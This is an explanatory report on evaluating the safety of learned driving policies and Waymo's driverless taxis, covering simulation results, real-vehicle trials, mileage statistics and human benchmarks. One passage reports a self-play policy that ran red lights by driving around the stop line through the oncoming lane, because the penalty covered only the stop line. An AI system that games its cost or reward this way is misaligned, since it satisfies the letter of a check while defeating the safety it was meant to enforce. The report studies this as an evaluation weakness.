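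Adding a learned policy to a conventional controller can also increase collisions. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) combined the two for driving through intersections, then tested the combination on motorway merges without retraining. Each method drove 1,000 episodes at each of three difficulty levels. At the two easier levels, neither the combination nor the controller alone had any collisions. At the hardest level, the combination collided in 16.7% of episodes and the controller alone in 12.2%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

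The paper attributes the result to speed habits the policy had learned at intersections. A developer who tested only the easier levels would have missed the problem. The experiment is a good reason to collect separate evidence for each part of the operational design domain (ODD).

### Self-play over 1.6 billion kilometres

In *self-play*, copies of one policy control all the simulated road users and learn from each other's journeys. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy this way over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The reward included penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The weights of these penalties differed between drivers, so some drove cautiously and a few were willing to drive against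 the traffic. The researchers set no safety budget and did not prove a bound on collisions.

The trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, over three times the 829,000 kilometres that human drivers in the United States average between police-reported crashes. This does not show that the policy is three times as safe, because every other driver in the test was a copy of the same policy. The researchers had also set every copy to prioritise safety and reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion. The average speed was only about 20 km/h, so the result is weak evidence about safety on motorways.

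The human crash rate also depends heavily on the roads and on what counts as a crash. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite another estimate, for San Francisco, of one crash per 24,800 kilometres.

The policy did less well among unfamiliar drivers. In Waymax, a simulator based on traffic that Waymo's vehicles recorded, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed all 187 and considered only five avoidable. In most of the others, another vehicle made a crash inevitable, or the scene began with a collision. Since each scene covers less than 100 metres, five avoidable collisions amount to at least one per 880 kilometres. That is over 3,000 times the rate of incidents in the researchers' own simulator, although these short scenes aren't comparable to ordinary driving.

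Benchmarks like this also count collisions that never happened. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports a collision rate in Waymax of 0.61% for the recorded human drives, compared with 0.43% for the self-play policy.

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it in a real car. They had much less computing power, and their neural networks were a tenth of the size. The better of their two policies on Waymax collided in 2.2% of scenes. On one set of routes in CARLA, another driving simulator, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for the Gigaflow policy. Yet one of them hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as the Gigaflow policy did. Much of the gap in scores came from running red lights, ignoring stop signs and leaving the route, which a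 collision count would not include.

The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. In about 16% of them, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane. During training, the penalty applied only to crossing that line, which did not extend across the oncoming lane. A cost function with the same gap would let an algorithm run red lights this way without violating its constraint.

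The researchers also tested how the policy handled priority in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Two cars running the same policy can coordinate this way, but a human driver would probably expect the car on the main road to go first. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. Sisask and colleagues consider their policy's collision rate too high for real-world use.

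### Collisions per episode, expected cost and risk per hour

Experiments usually measure collisions per episode, whereas the theorems bound expected cost and a safety case needs the risk per hour or kilometre in the operational design domain. Most experiments don't provide enough evidence to convert one of these measures into another.

The complete version of the merging policy from Li and colleagues crashed about once in 240 simulated merges. If a car merged every half hour, that would be one crash in 120 hours of driving. This crash rate is more than 8,000 times the hypothetical acceptance criterion of one collision in two million merges. The rate on real roads could be higher or lower. To estimate it, a developer would need to know how often the car meets each level of traffic and whether the simulated drivers react like real ones.

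The experiment was also too small to show that a policy is safe. Even with no collisions, 400 merges would show only that the collision rate is below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence.

Counting collisions per episode can be misleading if episodes differ in length. Suppose one policy collides in 10 of 100 episodes that average 400 metres, and another collides in five of 100 episodes that average 100 metres. The second has half as many collisions per episode but twice as many per kilometre. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) found a similar effect when preparing policies for a real car. One policy appeared to become safer largely because its episodes had become shorter and its driving more cautious.

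Some studies report improvements only as effect sizes, which measure an improvement relative to the variation in the results. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) used recorded traffic from Waymo and nuPlan to test a method that predicts future constraint violations. They found statistically significant reductions in cost, with effect sizes of 0.70 to 0.83. These results are good evidence that the method helps, but a safety assessor can't use them to work out how often the car would crash.

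Results from different simulators are hard to compare, even when they are in the same units. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the simulated cars crashed about once every 30 minutes. The Gigaflow policy had one incident in 17.5 years of driving, or about 150,000 hours. This 300,000-fold difference is probably due as much to differences between the two tests as to differences between the policies.

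### The gap between the simulator and the road

In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how a gain in a simulator carried over to a full-size electric van. They used two published versions of a driving policy called ReCogDrive. The first had learned by imitating human drivers, and the second was trained further by reinforcement learning, with its score in the simulator NAVSIM as the reward. This further training raised the average score over 12,118 simulated scenes from 0.861 to 0.904 out of 1.

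Each version then made six attempts at a 144-metre route with one left curve, driving the van at no more than 4 m/s (14 km/h). The safety driver, who did not know which version was in control, stopped every attempt between 30 and 57 metres from the start, in the first half of the curve, where the planned path led towards the inner kerb. Both versions completed all their drives on a straight 60-metre route.

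The version with reinforcement learning got further in all six pairs, averaging 51.6 metres compared with 41.2 for the other version. The simulator correctly predicted which version was better, but a score of 0.904 did not indicate that the van would fail to get round a bend at the speed of a bicycle. A developer could have used the simulator to choose between the two versions, but not as evidence that either was safe.

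The gap might be smaller for a commercial car, because neither version had trained on data from this van. Six pairs are also too few to estimate the size of the improvement precisely. The researchers' 95% interval runs from a loss of half the route to a gain of slightly more than half.

A gain in simulation can disappear on new scenes in the same simulator. Huang and colleagues repeatedly retrained other policies on the best plans those policies had proposed. Retrained versions of a published policy gained about 0.05 on the scenes used to evaluate them during training, but lost 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston, a city they had not trained on. About 70% of this drop also appeared in new recordings from the training cities, so most of it was not specific to Boston.

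The researchers keep a set of test scenes hidden from training. A new policy replaces the old one only if a statistical test on these scenes confirms that it is better. They proved that the test has at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy that is no better, provided that the scenes are drawn independently of each other and of both policies. In an experiment with 76 pairs of policies, the test accepted 11 of the 12 new policies that were better and none of the 59 that were worse.

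This guarantee depends on the test rather than the learning, so it works for neural networks of any size. It would suit a manufacturer that retrains its policy between software updates. But the test only compares average scores, so a version with a better average could still crash more often.

To be credible evidence, a simulator should predict the results of real drives that its developers did not use to tune it. Predicting which version is better is not enough. For the van, the simulator would also have had to predict how often the safety driver would intervene, and that the van would drift towards the kerb. For merging, it would have to reproduce how human drivers respond when a car tries to join.

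The simulator also has to vary properties that developers cannot know exactly. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated vehicle slightly different steering, acceleration and tyre grip, and hid these values from the policy. Policies trained without the variation in steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA, because they steered too much or too little. Moving a policy to a real car is likely to be harder than moving it between two simulators.

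Newer simulators reconstruct real scenes from recordings, which should make the camera images more realistic. *Argus* (2026) used several of them to test a policy that learned to drive from camera images through self-play. The scenes lasted about 20 seconds in one set and 5.5 seconds in another. Merges took more than ten seconds in the experiments by Li and colleagues, so the 5.5-second scenes were too short to contain one.

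### Trials on real vehicles

Policies trained in simulation have driven real cars, mostly over short distances. In *MILER* (2026), two vehicles drove 17.3 kilometres in total on a test track with hairpin bends, trees and construction barriers, at up to 33.6 km/h. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a 1.9-kilometre route and speeds of up to about 40 km/h. Such trials show that a policy can work outside the simulator, but they are far too short to measure risk. Driving 17.3 kilometres without a collision would only show, with 95% confidence, that collisions happen less than once every 5.8 kilometres on average.

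*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a much larger trial on the I-24 motorway in Nashville in November 2022. Researchers ran controllers based on reinforcement learning on 100 vehicles to smooth traffic, a narrower task than driving the whole journey. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar controller, to which researchers added an explicit safety wrapper for use on real vehicles rather than relying on the learned policy alone.

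Learning on a real vehicle is rarer and requires a way to handle early mistakes. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a person took over when necessary. The vehicle behaved almost randomly for the first 10,000 steps and needed frequent help, but by 80,000 steps it could complete the route on its own. *ReBound* (2026) trained a small car on a real track and assumed that the car could recover from any collision, an assumption that would be dangerous on a motorway.

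### A safety proof and a remote-controlled car

The strongest combination of theory and experiment is in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026). They proved that, with a stated probability, their algorithm SOOPER keeps its expected cost within the budget in every episode and has sublinear regret. They then used it to train a real remote-controlled race car.

SOOPER starts from a safe baseline policy, as OptPess-LP does, but it can switch to the baseline in the middle of an episode. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the car takes the action and then follows the baseline. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the cost so far is 0.2. If the estimate is 0.25, the total is 0.45 and the car may go ahead. If the estimate is 0.35, the total is 0.55 and the baseline takes over. (The actual algorithm gives later costs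 less weight.)

SOOPER works with continuous positions and speeds, whereas Liu and colleagues designed their algorithm for a table of states. The race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, and the software controlled it 60 times a second. The baseline came from a simulator based on the car's physics. The researchers repeated the experiment five times. The measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and by the end the car earned about twice as much reward as the baseline.

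In simulated tasks, SOOPER was also the only one of four algorithms to meet the constraint every time. However, the proof does not strictly cover the tested version. It assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution, that the car's dynamics are smooth with known limits, and that the uncertainty estimates are reliable. The tested version estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among a group of neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in their experiments but did not prove that they are.

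The task was also much easier than merging, because the tyres did not move, there were no other drivers to react to the car, and a motion-capture system supplied its position. A full-size car would need its own sensors, and its baseline would have to be safe in traffic.

*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an earlier algorithm that had no violations after training in driving tasks that connected real hardware to a simulation. The paper proves that the learned policy converges to the best safe policy, but this doesn't limit violations during training.

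Most other papers on algorithms with regret or violation bounds use driving only as a motivating example, if they mention it at all. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, 2023) uses it this way. There seems to be no published trial in which an algorithm with a zero-violation proof controlled a full-size car in traffic.

Like the earlier guarantees, SOOPER's covers only expected cost. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability limits on reaching particular states to future work.

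## Evidence from vehicles on the road

The electric van and the remote-controlled race car drove far too little to show how often they would crash in traffic. Driverless taxis have now driven hundreds of millions of miles, which is enough to settle some questions about their crash rates, but not whether they kill fewer people than human drivers.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a fatal failure in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, a fleet has to drive so far that a clean record would be unlikely at rate F:

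e^(−Fn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C)/F

To show with 95% confidence that it meets a target failure rate, a fleet must drive about three times the average distance between failures at that rate without a failure. Similarly, showing that no more than one merge in two million ends in a collision requires about six million merges without a collision.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the rule to American road deaths. The 2013 rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

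This is the most favourable case, in which there are no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Meeting these requirements would also show only that the fleet is no worse than the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a 20% lower death rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is better.

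The calculation also treats the human death rate as a known constant, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The rate is an average over all kinds of roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, while a taxi on city streets faces different risks.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its four oldest markets accounted for 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Those four markets added 92 million in the next six months, so Waymo probably passed RAND's 275 million in July.

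Waymo's record includes at least one fatal crash. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes how a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025. The crash killed someone in one of the cars, and that car bumped an empty Waymo. No driving policy in the Waymo could have done much about this, but the usual statistics count every crash a vehicle is involved in, for both human drivers and Waymo.

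The number of miles required also depends on the benchmark. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. Their data cover the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024 and exclude freeways. The rate is 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles, twice RAND's figure, partly because a crash with two vehicles counts twice. At this rate, the zero-event rule requires only 136 million miles.

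At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements in 271.3 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level if Waymo had had one, but not if it had had two. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about fatalities. It points instead to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful but depends on the simulation.

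The EU's indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours is even harder to demonstrate. A fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death, which is 750 million miles at 25 mph.

### Waymo's crash record

There is much more data on less severe crashes. The table shows Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers in the same places, on surface streets only, for 271.3 million miles. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

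| Outcome | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. The first row is the most sensitive to missing data because it includes only three crashes. Waymo classes a crash as serious only if the police report does, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double the count, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

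The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, average human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. By the zero-event rule, Waymo would need 13.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than the average driver.

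Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. Its vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% below the human benchmark of 404. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below the benchmark, at 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those 48, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

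A car could provoke such crashes by braking abruptly. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of this in federal crash reports from all operators. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. If automated cars stopped unexpectedly, they should be stationary at impact more often than human-driven cars in rear-end crashes, but Jang found them stationary less often (52% against 65%). This is some evidence against abrupt braking as the explanation, although a car can brake abruptly without stopping.

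None of these figures measure how safely the cars join a freeway. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo says it has only limited mileage on them. In November 2026 California regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. This is consistent with the low crash rate on city streets, because an average over 271 million miles can hide a serious weakness in a part of the operational design domain where the cars rarely drive, or leave that part out altogether.

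### An outside check

Waymo publishes its own comparison, but the comparison uses crash reports that the company must file with the federal government and methods from peer-reviewed papers. The latest of these papers covers 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues did the comparison independently, except that they used Waymo's mileage figures.

The main problem was that companies have had to report much smaller incidents than human drivers do, who don't usually call the police about a scratched bumper. Three researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the vehicle. They started with 977 incidents involving all operators and excluded any that happened on private property, happened with the automation switched off, or were not really crashes. Of the remaining 736, they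 classed 159 as reportable or possibly reportable.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, so there was a one-in-three chance of seeing none even if the cars were only as safe as human drivers.

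The study was too small to settle some other questions. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, for a ratio of 1.19, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's more recent data cover over five times the mileage and include nine injury crashes with cyclists, against an expected 65. The methods differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the earlier ratio was mostly noise.

The researchers judged incidents from the operators' own descriptions, which is a weakness. Of the incidents they classed as not reportable, 16% had some police involvement. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, counting all of those incidents would add about 49 crashes and raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

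Nobody can repeat this analysis for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. Companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. Cruise, a driverless taxi company that has since stopped operating, had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation but did not publish its driverless mileage.

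### Which human drivers to compare with

The human benchmark is the most disputed part of these comparisons. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human crash rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure is more than five times as high, which makes its cars look safer.

Part of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so it multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. This adjustment accounts for nearly the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, the benchmarks still differ by a factor of about 3.6 after the adjustment, presumably because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area.

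Waymo's method seems better in principle, because a taxi that spends its day in the city centre should be compared with other cars there. But the correction is large enough to need checking. A harsh test is to compare Waymo's own injury crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, with the lower human rate of 1.27. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower, so there is a benefit, although its size is uncertain.

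Another objection is that Waymo's cars are often empty, so fewer people can get hurt. In Jang's data, 44% of crashes with an occupied driverless car involved an injury, compared with 14% for empty ones and 66% for human drivers. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for crash rates, but the injury figures probably still make the driving look somewhat safer than it is.

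Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but their age explains little of the difference in insurance claims. In a study of 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all cars. Compared with recent models only, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Comparisons with professional drivers have been less successful. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes was 1.5 times that of taxis and other for-hire vehicles in New York. They later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). The comparison was also weak because it counted only three Waymo crashes, so the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.3 to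 4.4. One of the three was the San Francisco crash in which the Tesla hit the line of waiting cars, and without it the ratio would have been 1.0.

A more basic problem is that the crash statistics compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, while the new UN rules require the standard of a competent and careful driver. Waymo has tested its collision avoidance against a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but says that nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them. Careful drivers would need an injury crash rate about 5.6 times lower than the average to match Waymo's 82% reduction. That seems like a large difference, but the data do not rule it out.

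Careful driving also involves more than reacting quickly. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a Waymo crash during a school drop-off in Santa Monica and cites the safety researcher Phil Koopman's view that the car should be compared with a driver who adapts to the context. A careful driver might have slowed down well before there was anything to react to.

### Warning signs before a crash

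Safety performance indicators include *lagging* indicators, such as crashes and injuries, and *leading* indicators, such as near misses and following too closely. Leading indicators can reveal a problem sooner because the events they track are more frequent, so they need much less data. For example, showing that no more than one merge in 10,000 brings the car within two seconds of a collision takes about 30,000 merges without such an event, compared with six million for the limit on collisions.

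Near misses are useful as evidence only if they are related to crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of several indicators to a UN working group, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The researchers checked how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving. They used SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from people driving their own cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

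Distance headway, the distance to the vehicle in front, had an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision had one of 0.832. The area under the curve is the probability that an indicator gives a randomly chosen crash a higher danger rating than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1.

These scores are good, but not good enough to predict individual crashes. An indicator that scores 0.88 could have a threshold that catches 80% of crashes and wrongly flags 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, that threshold would flag about 25,000 harmless stretches for every crash it caught. Such an indicator is better for comparing months or software versions than for judging a single merge.

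The result is also relevant to the merging car's cost function, which assigns a cost when the time to collision is short. The study supports using time to collision as a sign of danger, but it does not show how to convert a cost budget into a crash rate.

The SHRP2 crashes also involved human drivers, whose crashes differ from those of automated cars. The gap to the vehicle ahead may be a good indicator of crash risk for drivers who tend to run into other cars, but it is a much weaker one for a Waymo, which is far more likely to be hit from behind. Developers would need to recheck the indicators with data from automated fleets.

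### What a software update does to old evidence

The zero-event rule assumes that the probability of failure stays the same. A software update can change it, and then the miles driven before the update reflect the old software's probability of failure.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too little data for each. It points out that recent driving makes up a larger share of the total, and that earlier research on technologies such as automatic emergency braking also combined different systems. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of the service, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a newly released version is safe.

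Suppose Waymo released new software every month. In the first half of 2026, it drove about 15 million miles per month in its four oldest markets. Over that distance, human drivers would have had nearly 60 crashes with a reported injury and Waymo about ten, so a month is enough to confirm a large advantage. Human drivers would have had only about three crashes with a serious injury, so even a month with none would barely show that the new version was no worse than human drivers. For deaths, reaching RAND's figure would take 18 months, and the software would have changed 17 times by then.

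Pooling can also hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and then a new version has three times that rate. After another 10 million miles, the pooled rate would rise only to 0.72. The company would notice the problem much sooner if it tracked the new version separately.

Miles driven before a software update can still count as evidence about the new version. If an update changes only the display for passengers, for example, the crash record clearly need not start again from zero. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes research on how much evidence can carry over. It uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the lowest confidence in the system consistent with those beliefs.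 Earlier work showed how safe operation before a change can support a claim about the new version if the assessor has reason to believe the change was an improvement. Other researchers proposed releasing a system in stages, with each period of safe driving justifying a somewhat larger fleet.

This relies heavily on the belief that the update is an improvement. For a retrained neural network, that belief needs separate evidence, because training can improve average performance while making some situations worse. Waymo evaluates each candidate version against acceptance criteria before release, and describes its crash record after deployment as a check on that process.

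### When the records leave out too much

A failure count is also less informative when the type of each failure isn't recorded. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* considers a runtime monitor, which can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. In one example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and four mistakes, two of each kind. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor would not know how many of the four were failures to brake.

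The paper shows that making cautious assumptions about details missing from a log can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, so cautious analysis cannot replace a better log. The paper's example log records the speed, distance and closing speed for each decision, along with the driving conditions and software version.

Even a detailed log cannot always show whether the monitor needed to brake. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on how they model the other drivers.

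Federal crash reports have similar gaps. Jang used a large language model to classify the operators' written descriptions and compared its classifications with the coded fields in the same reports. Of the 512 cases in which a police agency was named, the model classed 240 as not reportable to the police, and 237 of those 240 descriptions did not mention police involvement. In 26 crashes, the coded contact areas indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang attributes this to how operators describe the crashes.

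Towing, too, is a misleading measure of severity. It makes these crashes look more serious than they are, because operators also tow automated vehicles that cannot resume driving themselves, for example after a sensor breaks. There were 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, but this difference does not mean that automated vehicles suffer more damage.

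### Whether the record says anything about reinforcement learning

Waymo's public safety data measure the safety of the complete service, including the sensors, the driving policy, the choice of streets and the staff who advise the cars remotely. The data would look the same if engineers had programmed every manoeuvre by hand. They contain no reference to reinforcement learning, regret bounds or zero-violation guarantees.

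To find out whether a learning method made the cars safer, a company would have to compare versions that differ only in how the policy was trained. Suppose the old version has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the new one has 20% fewer. With Kalra and Paddock's 95% confidence and 80% chance of detection, each version would have to drive about 415 million miles. At 15 million miles a month, that would take more than two years for each version, and the company could make no other changes to the software during that time. Leading indicators could show a difference much sooner if they predict crashes equally well for both versions.
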